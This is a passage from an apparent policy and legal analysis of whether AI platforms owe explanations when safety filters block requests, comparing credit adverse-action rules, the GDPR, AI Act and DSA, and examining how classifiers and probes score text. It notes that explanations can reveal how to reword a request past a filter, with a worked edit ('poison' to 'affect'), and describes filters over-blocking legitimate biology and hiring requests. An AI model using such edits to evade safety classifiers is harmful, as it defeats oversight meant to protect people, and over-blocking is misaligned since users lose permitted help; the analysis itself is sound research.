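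Circular 2023-03 caused more disagreement. The CFPB publishes a sample form with stock reasons, such as insufficient income for the amount requested. In the circular, it warned lenders not to choose the closest reason if it wasn't the real one. In one example, a lender cuts a customer's credit because of where she shops. According to Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications Based on AI* (2023), "purchasing history" would be too vague, and the lender would need to add details such as the type of shop, its location or the goods she bought. The law firm Skadden (2024) objected that nothing on the sample form is as specific as the location of a shop.

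The circular had some support in the existing rules. Venable (2023), another law firm, cites an example from Regulation B in which a lender that accepts references only from banks should give "insufficient bank references" as the reason, not the broader "insufficient credit references" printed on the form. Naming the shop, however, goes well beyond that example.

Platforms would face the same dispute, because a sample form is essentially a list of reason codes. Software can handle a short list easily, but senders are tempted to choose a code that only roughly fits. Under the CFPB's 2023 view, a platform with five codes would have to write a more specific reason whenever none of them was accurate, and it could never leave the field empty.

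The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The consumer-law group NCLC (2025) counts 67 documents in the same withdrawal and notes that the CFPB objected to issuing guidance in general, without criticising the reasoning in any particular document. The circulars had never been binding, since the CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* describes them as policy statements that impose no legal requirements on outside parties. The statute, Regulation B and the official commentary remained in force, so lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons.

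Regulation B has changed since then, but none of the April 2026 changes listed in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* affects the notice rules. Those changes removed the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could count as discrimination because of its results, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted special credit programmes. A separate rule of May 2026 dropped the reasons for denials from the data that lenders report about small-business loans. Small businesses can still get reasons for their own denials, but outsiders will no longer be able to use that data to see which reasons lenders give most often.

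### A notice for the pharmacist's question

Suppose a legislature applied the consumer credit rules to safety blocks but left out the exemption for declined card payments. Suppose a platform then blocked the pharmacist's question about insecticides, which had a toxicology page attached.

Suppose also that the filter works like a scorecard. It adds up risk points and blocks any request that reaches 60. This request scores 71, while the average for requests that only just pass is 58. Relative to that average, a table of lethal doses on the attached page adds 14 points, the question about the nervous system adds 6, and the app's instruction to answer in full technical detail adds 3. The question about the antidote subtracts 10. Together, these differences account for the 13-point gap.

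The platform could then send the pharmacy firm this notice:

> On 14 September 2026 at 10:42, Example AI declined request 8c41 from your application. The model did not write an answer. The principal reasons were a table of lethal doses in the attached file, a question about how the substances affect the nervous system, and an instruction to answer in full technical detail. The attached file came from your toxicology database. The company that runs the database did not make this decision and cannot explain it. Example AI made this decision, and you can write to us at the address below.

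The notice is more useful to the firm than a `bio` code. The firm would learn that the pharmacist's wording wasn't the main problem, and it could have the app remove dose tables before attaching a page, which is an easier fix than the borrower in the earlier example had. If removing the tables brought the attachment's contribution down to the average, the request would score 57 and pass.

The notice would be useless to the pharmacist after 30 days, or even after 30 minutes if her patient is waiting. It would have to arrive in the same response as the refusal. It would also show an attacker which parts to remove. And the platform could write it only because this imaginary filter adds up points for features that people can name. (Real safety classifiers are usually neural networks, whose reasons are much harder to extract.)

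### Where the analogy breaks down

Lenders make far fewer decisions than platforms, and each one matters more. The hypothetical platform from earlier blocked 10,940 of its million requests. At one minute per block, an employee would need about 182 hours to check the reasons. Platforms would therefore have to generate reasons automatically, with nobody checking most of them. Many of the blocks would also be trivial, like the one that followed "hello!". A deployer's software can read thousands of reason codes, but an end user who kept getting formal notices would soon stop reading them.

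A credit denial also depends on a person's income and debts, which will still matter the next time she applies, while a block usually depends on a piece of text that the deployer can replace a minute later. The difference is smaller if the platform counts flags against an account and later suspends it, because the flags then work like entries in a credit file. In those cases, the FCRA is probably a better model than ECOA, because customers could see their flags and dispute the wrong ones before being suspended.

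Borrowers and attackers also respond differently to reasons. A borrower who pays off her debts improves her score and becomes a safer customer, while an attacker who rewords a request may improve its score and remain just as dangerous. Credit law offers little help with this problem. It exempts card payments declined on suspicion of fraud from its notice requirement, but probably not mainly to keep reasons from likely criminals, since it also exempts payments that fail because a card terminal is broken.

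The credit rules fail in a less obvious way when a platform blocks a whole subject on purpose, as Anthropic did with biology at the launch of Fable 5. Anthropic could have helped a biologist most by saying that the block was its policy and that rewording wouldn't help. Under Regulation B, a lender can't give its internal policy as the reason for a denial, and it owes no adverse action notice if it doesn't offer that type of credit at all. A platform that copied these rules might search a harmless question for suspicious phrases to cite, or might explain nothing. Platform rules should instead require a sentence stating the policy whenever a block is deliberate.

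### What critics say, and whether the notices help

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) examines explanations that pick out a few factors and leave out the rest. It distinguishes a principal reason, which shows what counted against someone ("Income insufficient"), from a counterfactual explanation, which shows what would have changed the result ("Had you earned $5,000 more, your request would have been approved"). The two can conflict because the factor that hurt an applicant most may be one she can't change, and the easiest one to change may have mattered little.

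Their main objection is that a listed factor doesn't clearly correspond to an action a person can take. An applicant who learns that her income is too low might take a better-paid job, which would reset her length of employment and could lead to another denial. She would have had no warning of this from the notice if it didn't list length of employment as a reason. This objection is less serious for blocked requests, because the deployer can edit the text directly and try again. But removing one passage can change how a classifier interprets the rest, so an edit may have unintended effects.

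Barocas and colleagues also point out that an explanation may be out of date by the time someone acts on it, because lenders retrain their models. They discuss a proposal to treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that a lender must approve an applicant who makes the recommended changes. Platforms could hardly accept this, because if Anthropic found attackers using an edit it had recommended, it would have to block the edited requests too. But it could at least tell deployers when it retrains the classifier, so they know the old advice might no longer work.

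Choosing which factors to disclose also gives the decision maker power over the person affected. In the scorecard example, the lender could lawfully lead with either debt or payment history, and it might pick whichever was less likely to cause a dispute. A platform could likewise blame the customer's wording when an unusually broad filter was the larger cause. Barocas and colleagues want the law to require decision makers to disclose how they choose reasons. A platform could do this once, in its documentation, without revealing anything about individual requests. Barocas and colleagues also warn that offering many alternative explanations, or letting people test changes freely, could eventually reveal the whole model.

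There is little evidence that the notices help borrowers. When Congress added the duty in 1976, it expected a "pervasive and valuable educational benefit" because people would learn what was wrong with their applications. More than forty years later, Barocas and colleagues called for research into what people do with such explanations and which ones help them act. The Reddit study, which followed users' later posts, is more direct evidence that explanations can change behaviour, although it has limits.

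The notices may do more good inside the lender. A company that has to give accurate reasons must know what its model relies on, and it may find mistakes or discrimination while preparing them. This benefit doesn't require applicants to read their letters, but the lender does need a reasonable alternative if it can't explain its model, such as a simpler scorecard. A platform that had to give up a biology classifier it couldn't explain might replace it with a list of forbidden words, which would probably block more pharmacists, even though the platform could give each one an exact reason.

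## Rights to an explanation in data protection, AI and platform law

Credit rules bind only lenders. The EU has four broader laws that make companies explain certain decisions: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the Platform-to-Business Regulation. California and Colorado have narrower rules. These laws mostly don't cover a deployer whose supplier has refused a request, because legislators wrote them for other relationships, such as those between a company and the people it profiles, a website and the people who post on it, or a marketplace and its sellers.

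### When a block counts as an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human step in. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

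These rights belong to people, so the pharmacist could have both of them, but the pharmacy firm has neither.

Most classifier blocks are fully automated, because nobody looks at the request first. A block probably uses the pharmacist's personal data if the firm links her question to her account or to a safety identifier. If the firm sends no identifier, the platform may be unable to tell who asked.

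It is harder to assess whether a block affects the pharmacist significantly. The GDPR's examples of significant decisions are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. A single block will rarely qualify, because a pharmacist who can phone the poison centre loses only a few minutes. Losing an account she needs for her work might qualify. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied Article 22 to Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts, but those drivers had lost their income.

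The GDPR also defines profiling as the automated evaluation of a person, including her reliability or behaviour. A system that counts flags against a user and then applies stricter filters to her does this, but a classifier that scores one question evaluates only a piece of text. Data protection law, like credit law, therefore covers account-level enforcement more readily than single blocks.

Another complication is that two companies are often involved. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a German credit agency that scored how likely people were to repay and sent the scores to lenders. The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (the law firm Michalsons quotes the ruling). The privacy lawyer Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated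 individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 therefore fall on the agency as well as the lender. If they fell only on the lender, the applicant might get no explanation, because the lender doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

The SCHUFA ruling could matter to companies that supply moderation scores. Suppose a deployer uses OpenAI's moderation service and automatically bans every user whose messages score above a limit. By the Court's reasoning, OpenAI might have made a decision about those users, even though the deployer chose the limit. But the ruling covers scores of a person's ability to pay, and a moderation score rates a message, so a court would have to extend the ruling considerably to apply it here.

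With a fixed classifier, the platform both scores the request and blocks it, so there is less doubt about who decided. The platform might still argue that the pharmacist should ask the firm for an explanation. The GDPR places the duty to explain on the "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data. Platforms often handle customers' data as "processors", which only follow the controller's instructions. But the pharmacy firm never instructed the platform to run the classifier and can't switch it off, so the platform looks more like the controller for that step, though this seems unsettled.

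### What the explanation has to contain

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, as the research programme AlgoSoc noted shortly before the EU adopted the AI Act. The CJEU largely settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check found her credit too weak. Dun & Bradstreet, which ran the check, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed contradicted the refusal, because it showed very good credit.

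An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough. The enforcement authority declined to enforce the ruling, so CK went to court again. The second court appointed an expert to determine what the company would have to disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which different data would have earned the same value. The expert also wanted her to receive a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

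The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", in a form she could understand. Neither a formula nor a description of every step would be short and clear enough. The company must make clear which of her data it used, and the complexity of its system doesn't excuse it from this duty. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which Barocas and colleagues would call a counterfactual explanation.

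The CJEU answered questions premised on an automated decision and did not decide whether refusing a €10 phone contract is significant enough for Article 22. The case is therefore better evidence of what an explanation must contain than of which decisions need one.

If the same standard applied to the pharmacist's question, a `bio` code would almost certainly fail, and so would a copy of the classifier. A message like this might pass:

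> An automatic filter checked your question together with a page from our toxicology database. It blocks text that resembles a request for help with poisoning people. It would not have blocked your question without the table of lethal doses on that page.

The last sentence would help an honest user most, but it would also help an attacker. The Court presented such a comparison as only one acceptable method, so a platform could argue for giving a general account of what the filter looks for instead. It could not use a stock sentence that didn't match what happened. Dun & Bradstreet's "equal weighting" appeared to contradict the refusal, and the Court held that the company would have to explain any difference between the score it disclosed and the one the phone company received.

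The pharmacist would also have to ask, and the GDPR normally gives a company a month to answer. Like the 30 days in the credit rules, that is too slow for her, but it could be quick enough for someone disputing a suspension.

People also have a right to a copy of their personal data, which doesn't depend on Article 22. The Court treats data that a company generates about someone, such as a credit profile, as that person's personal data. The flags and classifier scores that a platform stores under a user's account would probably count too. The user could therefore ask how many flags she has, even if no single block affected her enough to require an explanation. Under zero data retention, the platform may have little or nothing to give her.

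### Trade secrets and the risk of evasion

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it could withhold its method as a trade secret. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known in the trade, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to protect it. A classifier's threshold could well fit that definition.

The CJEU ruled that a company relying on a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much that person may see. The same applies when the information includes other people's data. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret, and the Court ruled that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. The GDPR's preamble allows limits on access to protect secrets, but these should not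 lead to "a refusal to provide all information".

Platforms also want to withhold details that would help people evade a safety filter. Article 23 of the GDPR lets the EU or a member state restrict the right to an explanation for purposes such as public security, preventing crime, and protecting the rights and freedoms of others. But a platform can't create such a restriction in its terms of service. It has to be in legislation, which must specify matters such as the restriction's scope, the categories of data and the safeguards against abuse.

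Without such legislation, a platform could still show the details to the authority and argue that disclosing them to the customer would endanger others. This could work quite well for suspensions. An official could read the whole file, confirm that the platform had a real reason and let it give the customer a shorter version. It would work badly for ordinary blocks, because if even 1% of the 10,940 blocks in the earlier example led to a dispute, the authority would have about 109 cases to weigh for every million requests.

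The right to an explanation looks likely to survive the EU's current reforms. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. It would have rewritten Article 22 of the GDPR to make automated decisions easier to justify. The digital rights network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the first compromise among member states appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reported that a June draft in the European Parliament largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions proposed by Parliament's civil liberties committee. Member states agreed their negotiating position in October, but White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported that Parliament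 still had to settle its own before talks could start. The existing article applies until the two sides agree on a text.

### Explanations under the AI Act

The AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation, which also covers some decisions that a human makes. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, someone can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the main elements of that decision. The organisation that used the system owes the explanation. (The Act calls this organisation the deployer. For the pharmacy app, that would be the hospital, and the firm would be the "provider".)

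The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act applies only to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so its main use is for decisions that the GDPR's right to an explanation doesn't cover because a person made the final decision.

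Neither a general chatbot nor its safety filter is on the list, so the pharmacist has no right under Article 86 to learn why a filter blocked her question. Job applicants may have that right if an employer uses AI to rank them and a filter interferes with the ranking.

Article 86 has no exception for trade secrets. The right is limited only by exceptions and restrictions in other EU or national law, so a platform would have to find a basis there for its usual concerns. The organisation has to explain the system's role, not its inner workings, so it may rarely need to reveal a secret. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC calls for guidelines that would make organisations explain such decisions without waiting for a request. People who don't know that an AI system was involved are unlikely to ask.

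It is unclear whether anyone can use the Article 86 right yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a separate EU law, amended the AI Act in July 2026. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general start date and doesn't postpone Article 86, but it does postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex moves those rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, because technical standards and national authorities were late. An applicant could argue that the right already applies because Article 86 refers directly to the list of uses, which is already in the Act. An employer would answer that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027, and this seems the more natural reading.

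The Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. Many products built on AI models switch to a new model every few months. Such a switch could count as a significant design change, but the amending regulation doesn't settle whether it does.

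### What the AI Act makes platforms tell the companies that build on them

Article 53 of the AI Act comes closest to a general duty to inform deployers. It requires suppliers of general-purpose models to give those who build on a model enough documentation to understand what it can and can't do. The documentation must include the acceptable use policy, the permitted input and output formats and the tools needed for integration. Suppliers can protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and most open-source models are exempt.

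This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the July amendments did not postpone it. Suppliers have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market. The documentation describes the model in general, so a platform could comply with Article 53 by publishing a policy that bans help with biological weapons, and then block the pharmacist's question without telling the firm anything. Describing in advance which legitimate subjects the filters tend to block would probably fit the purpose of the duty, because over-blocking limits what the model can do for a customer.

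Article 13 is more detailed but covers only high-risk systems. Their providers must write instructions that explain the system's accuracy, its limitations and the circumstances that could make it risky. If a hiring tool sometimes receives no answer because a filter blocked its request, the instructions should warn employers of this. The tool's provider can give that warning only if the platform has told it how the filter behaves. Article 13 applies from December 2027, along with the other high-risk rules.

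Article 25 requires a company that supplies an AI model for a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the system's provider, specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. A hiring software company could use this to ask for a reason code and a request ID with every block, because it can't supervise its product properly without knowing when the model failed to process an application. The Act doesn't mention blocks, so the platform could dispute whether the company needs this information. The amending regulation strengthens the company's position by allowing authorities to fine breaches of this duty.

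Under the same article, when a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell the company about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The rule on written agreements has no such opt-out, though a platform could presumably refuse to sell to makers of hiring tools.

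### Statements of reasons under platform law

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to what deployers want, because companies must give these explanations without being asked. Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information for their users. A hosting service must send a user a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes their content, or suspends their service or account, because the content is illegal or breaks the host's terms. The user can be a business or a person.

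The statement must arrive by the time the restriction takes effect. It must describe the restriction and its duration, the facts behind it, any use of automation, the legal or contractual rule, why the content broke that rule and how to contest the decision. This information must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". The article has no express exception for trade secrets or security, although the word "reasonably" gives services some discretion over how much detail to provide. A service can skip the statement if it has no contact details for the user, if the content is deceptive bulk advertising or if an authority ordered the removal.

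This would be a large improvement for a suspended deployer. The developer who complained on OpenAI's forum wrote that an answer to his appeal identified neither the prompt nor the policy involved. Under Article 17, a service would normally have to identify both from the start.

But a single blocked request probably does not fall under the article. The platform processes the pharmacy app's question and returns an answer. It may keep a copy for 30 days, but it does so to detect abuse, not because the firm asked it to store anything. Blocking the question also does not hide content that the firm had published, since the question was never going to appear in public.

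A suspension is a better fit if the platform also stores the customer's files, conversations or custom assistants at the customer's request. The customer then loses access to stored information because the platform objects to what they wrote, which looks much like a file-sharing site suspending an account. A platform could reply that it suspended the model service, which isn't hosting. The answer may differ between products from the same company, and between customers who use different features.

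The Platform-to-Business Regulation, which has applied since 2020, is the closest in purpose. It protects businesses that depend on an online intermediary to reach consumers, such as hotels on a booking site or developers in an app store. Under Article 4, an intermediary that restricts or suspends a business's goods or services must give it a statement of reasons by the time the restriction or suspension takes effect. The intermediary must normally give 30 days' notice before ending its whole service to a business. The statement must cite the specific facts and the ground in the intermediary's terms, and the intermediary must let the business clarify those facts through an internal complaints process.

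An intermediary may withhold the facts if another law forbids it to disclose them. It also owes no statement if it can show that it ended the whole service because the business repeatedly broke its terms. The second exception would be dangerous in a rule for safety blocks. The biology teacher from the earlier example could collect ten mistaken flags, and a platform might present them as ten violations. Customers with many false positives would then be the most likely to lose their right to a reason.

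Under current law, a company that sells model access is not an intermediary in this sense, because it supplies a component and doesn't connect the deployer with consumers. An AI company that runs an app directory inside its chatbot might be one. Even then, the pharmacy firm would probably not be covered, because its customers are hospitals and pharmacists acting professionally rather than consumers.

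The regulation may not last long either. The Commission's Digital Omnibus would repeal it, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Member states' position is hard to read from the titles of their drafts. In June, the title of the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) listed the regulation among those to amend and those to repeal, possibly because the document had lost its strikethroughs. The title of a Council negotiating mandate still lists it among the repeals. Göhsl (2026) points out in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* that the EU's Digital Markets Act borrows definitions from the regulation, so legislators would have to amend the Act before repealing the regulation. He thinks they should amend the Act anyway to adapt it to AI.

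### How specific the statements are in practice

The Digital Services Act also requires online platforms, other than small ones, to send their statements of reasons to a public database run by the Commission, with personal data removed. Companies have to give millions of these statements. Each entry uses mostly fixed fields, such as the type of restriction, the ground for it and the use of automation, so the database is in effect a very large collection of reason codes.

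Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci examined all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU submitted in the first 100 days. They compared the records with the platforms' own transparency reports and found that a remarkable share of the data was inconsistent, especially X's. They concluded that the platforms had only partly followed the database's structure, and that the structure didn't fully suit what the platforms needed to report. In *Automated Transparency* (2024), Kaushal and colleagues analysed 131 million statements from November 2023. They found some gains in transparency but considered compliance problematic because the database's format leaves so much to the platforms' discretion.

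These results come from the first few months, and platforms may have improved since. The database entry can also differ from the message the user receives, so a vague entry doesn't prove that the user got a vague explanation. But the Act already required statements to be "clear and specific", which evidently wasn't enough to produce consistent records. A rule for AI platforms would need well-defined codes, and someone would have to check samples of them against the underlying requests. Otherwise platforms could fill in every field without giving deployers anything they could act on.

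### California and Colorado

US states have mostly copied the approach of covering a few important kinds of decision. California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025. They apply to larger businesses that use it to replace or substantially replace human judgement in decisions about lending, housing, education, work or healthcare. A person can ask how the system's logic worked and how the business used the result to make a decision about her. Businesses that already use the technology must comply by 1 January 2027.

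California's rules are more explicit than the GDPR about what a business may withhold. A business need not reveal trade secrets, or information whose disclosure would weaken its ability to stop security incidents, resist malicious or illegal acts against it, or keep people physically safe. A platform could probably rely on these exceptions to protect the details of a weapons classifier, but they would be a much less convincing reason to hide that a filter had acted.

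Colorado's 2024 AI law, as enacted, went further. If an AI system contributed to an unfavourable decision on a matter such as a job or a loan, the company using it would have to give the principal reasons and explain how much the system had contributed. The person could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible. Legislators then postponed the start to 30 June 2026 and continued to debate narrower replacements, so companies should check the current text.

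### Two cases

Suppose a patient in Vienna asks her clinic's chatbot whether it is dangerous to take her epilepsy medicine with a painkiller. The platform's biology filter blocks the question, and the chatbot replies that it can't help.

Suppose also that an employer has built a hiring tool on the same platform. The tool receives 400 applications, and the filter blocks three from microbiologists whose CVs describe research on anthrax. The platform reports each blocked request as a successful response with no content. The tool treats the empty response as a score of zero and rejects all three applicants.

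| Law | Patient | Rejected applicant | Company that built the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Can ask for stored flags; gets an explanation only if the block affects her seriously | Yes, from the employer, if no person made the decision | No right of its own |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No, except in uses such as emergency triage | Yes, but probably not before December 2027 | No |
| AI Act, supplier duties | No | No | General documentation now; more for high-risk systems from December 2027 |
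| Digital Services Act | No | No | Possibly, after a suspension |
| Platform-to-Business Regulation | No | No | Only if it sells to consumers through an intermediary |
| California's rules, for a person living there | Probably not | Yes, if no person made the decision | No |

The patient has almost no right to learn why the filter blocked her question. She can call a pharmacist, so the block probably doesn't affect her enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. It might apply if the clinic used the chatbot to decide who gets an appointment, because a block could then keep her from seeing a doctor, but even then the explanation could arrive a month too late. The clinic and the platform would also have to respect the GDPR's stricter limits on automated decisions based on health data.

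The applicants are in a much better position. Recruitment without human involvement is one of the GDPR's own examples of automated decision-making, and the employer would have to show that one of the exceptions in Article 22 allowed it to decide this way. It would also owe each applicant an explanation of what its tool did, which is that a safety filter stopped the tool from assessing the application and the tool treated the missing result as a bad one. "Your experience did not meet our requirements" would be false, because the model had produced no assessment of their experience.

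If a recruiter had reviewed the scores and made the final choice, the rejection might no longer be fully automated, and the explanation rights under the GDPR and California law might not apply. The applicants would then need to rely on Article 86, which covers decisions that people make on the basis of an AI system's output. The hiring tool did give an output, a score of zero, though the employer might object that the model gave none.

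An honest employer could still give the wrong explanation if its software never recorded the refusals. The employer's own right to information from the platform is weak, because companies have no right of access under the GDPR. If the platform acts as the employer's processor, their contract must require the platform to help answer applicants' requests as far as possible, which might include confirming that a filter blocked a particular CV. For that to work, the employer must know which model request to ask about, and the platform must have kept a record of it. From December 2027, the written agreement under Article 25 could require a notice with each block. Until then, no law in the table clearly requires the platform to tell the employer that its model never assessed three of the 400 applications.

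## Whether a safety filter can state its true reason

Laws that require an explanation assume the company can find out why its system made a decision. A lender can read its reasons off a scorecard. But when a safety filter blocks the pharmacist's question about insecticides, the platform may have only a label and a number, and it has to reconstruct any fuller reason afterwards.

### How filters reach a verdict

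Many filters are trained classifiers. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional method, in which developers label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a written policy and the classifier learns to tell the two groups apart. The classifier then scores new text for each category of harm, and the platform blocks the text if a score passes a threshold. The category, score and threshold are directly available, but the rule behind the score is not, because the classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". It has learned whatever distinguished the unsafe examples, which might be dangerous intent or just the word "poison".

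A probe is a classifier that uses much less compute. It reads the main model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. A simple probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Anthropic trained with one harmfulness label for each whole exchange. The label doesn't show which sentence was harmful or which rule it broke, and the probe returns only a score.

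Some probes also show roughly where in the text their score came from. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested designs that take their score from the highest-scoring tokens (words or parts of words) or from the highest-scoring window of ten tokens. The platform can read that position directly from the probe. But the activations at one word also reflect the words before it, so the highest-scoring word may not be the cause.

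Platforms also combine filters, which makes the reason for a block harder to find. In Anthropic's system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Suppose the probe gives a request 2.0, the classifier gives it −0.5 and the threshold is 0.5. The combined score is 0.875, so the system blocks a request that the classifier alone would have allowed. An explanation of the classifier's score would then give reasons why the request was harmless. Cunningham and colleagues found that the two parts seem to rely on partly different signals, so we should expect such conflicting scores.

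The third kind of filter is a language model that reads the policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, takes a policy and a piece of text and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A deployer can read that reasoning immediately, although it may not be what produced the verdict. These models are slow, so OpenAI first uses small classifiers to find content about subjects such as biology, then has its internal policy-reading model review that content. OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than a model that reads the policy.

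Writing reasons takes considerable time. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed several guards, which are models that screen requests and answers. One that wrote its rationale before the verdict took 792 milliseconds per input. Another took 38 milliseconds to give a verdict and a further 1,453 to explain it. The paper's own guard, which reasons in internal states instead of words, took 57 milliseconds, and a separate model could write an explanation in another 245. A platform that explains only on request saves most of this time, but an explanation written after the verdict can't have contributed to the verdict.

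### Five explanations of one blocked question

Suppose a biology filter blocks any text that scores 0.70 or more, and the pharmacist asks, "How do organophosphate insecticides poison the nervous system, and which antidote should I give?" The question scores 0.78. The platform could explain the block in five ways.

| Explanation | What the platform could report | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
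| Category | Biology | The filter's own output |
| Score and threshold | 0.78, against a threshold of 0.70 | The filter's output and its settings |
| Passage that contributed most | "poison the nervous system" | Reruns with each phrase deleted |
| Smallest change that alters the result | Replace "poison" with "affect" | Reruns with different edits |
| Written rationale | "The user asks how a toxic substance harms people, which could help someone plan a poisoning." | Text from a language model |

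To find the passage, the platform deletes one phrase at a time and scores what remains. Without "organophosphate insecticides", the score falls to 0.61. Without "poison the nervous system", it falls to 0.53, the largest drop. Without the pharmacist's request for an antidote, it rises to 0.84, so that phrase was lowering the score. This is a simple form of attribution, which divides responsibility for a score among the parts of the text.

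The smallest change that lets a request pass is a counterfactual explanation of the block. If "affect" replaces "poison", the question scores 0.66 and passes, although its meaning barely changes. The edit shows that this filter reacts more to wording than to purpose, which the written rationale conceals. Real filters may do this too. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) cites a finding by Karne that guards and internal monitors are 1.1 to 6.4 times as likely to flag a request the model refuses as one it answers. Karne attributes this to explicit wording, which triggers both refusals and flags.

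The first two explanations are certain but don't help the pharmacist much. The next two would help the firm correct the request, but they depend on how the platform runs the tests. The rationale is the easiest to read, but it is the only one the platform could have written without running the filter.

### Evidence on attributions and edits

Researchers commonly test an attribution by deleting the words it highlights and measuring how far the classifier's confidence falls. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) applied this test to integrated gradients, a method that calculates each word's influence from the classifier's internal mathematics, on two collections of hateful and bullying posts. Deleting the highlighted words cut confidence by 0.72 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the classifier was relying on them. The study separately scored how well the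 highlights matched words that people had marked, because a highlighted word can look sensible even if it didn't influence the classifier.

Another classifier, trained to highlight the words that people highlight, did less well. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), the equivalent drop was 0.417, which suggests that the classifier also used the wider context and that its highlights would give a user only part of the reason.

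Hate speech is also a fairly easy case, because a single slur can decide the result. The pharmacy app is harder, because it sends a toxicology page with each question, and that page probably repeats the same alarming words. Deleting either the page or the phrase "poison the nervous system" from the question might leave the score at 0.78, because the other is still enough to trigger the filter. Removing one passage at a time would then wrongly suggest that neither mattered. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) raises this problem for toxicity, where several reasons can each be important but redundant together. In such cases there may be no single principal reason to report, even if the law requires one.

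Passing the deletion test doesn't guarantee that an attribution will expose a biased filter, either. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) found no clear link between how well explanations did on such tests and how well they revealed racial bias. Probes are harder still to explain, because causes must be traced through the main model's activations. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) compared three methods of doing this and found that, under its strict test of agreement, the methods ranked effect sizes differently in all four model families.

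A big advantage of counterfactuals is that a platform can check them. If it replaces "poison" with "affect" and the filter lets the question through, then the statement "this edit would have changed the result" is true for that version of the filter, even if the platform doesn't understand why.

It does need to run the check, because language models are poor at guessing these edits. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to make simple predictions, such as whether a person of a given age and education earned more than $50,000. They then asked each model to change the details so that its prediction would be reversed. They had collected the model's predictions for every combination of details, so they knew the smallest change that would work.

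When the models could make any edit, about 97% of their edits on the income task worked. Most were much larger than necessary, though, and across all three tasks only 2.89% were the smallest possible. When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest edit, the share that worked on the income task fell to 36%. The tasks used tables of numbers, while safety filters read free text, where the smallest edit is harder to define. A platform that sent deployers a model's suggested edits without testing them would probably often give bad advice.

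### Evidence on written rationales

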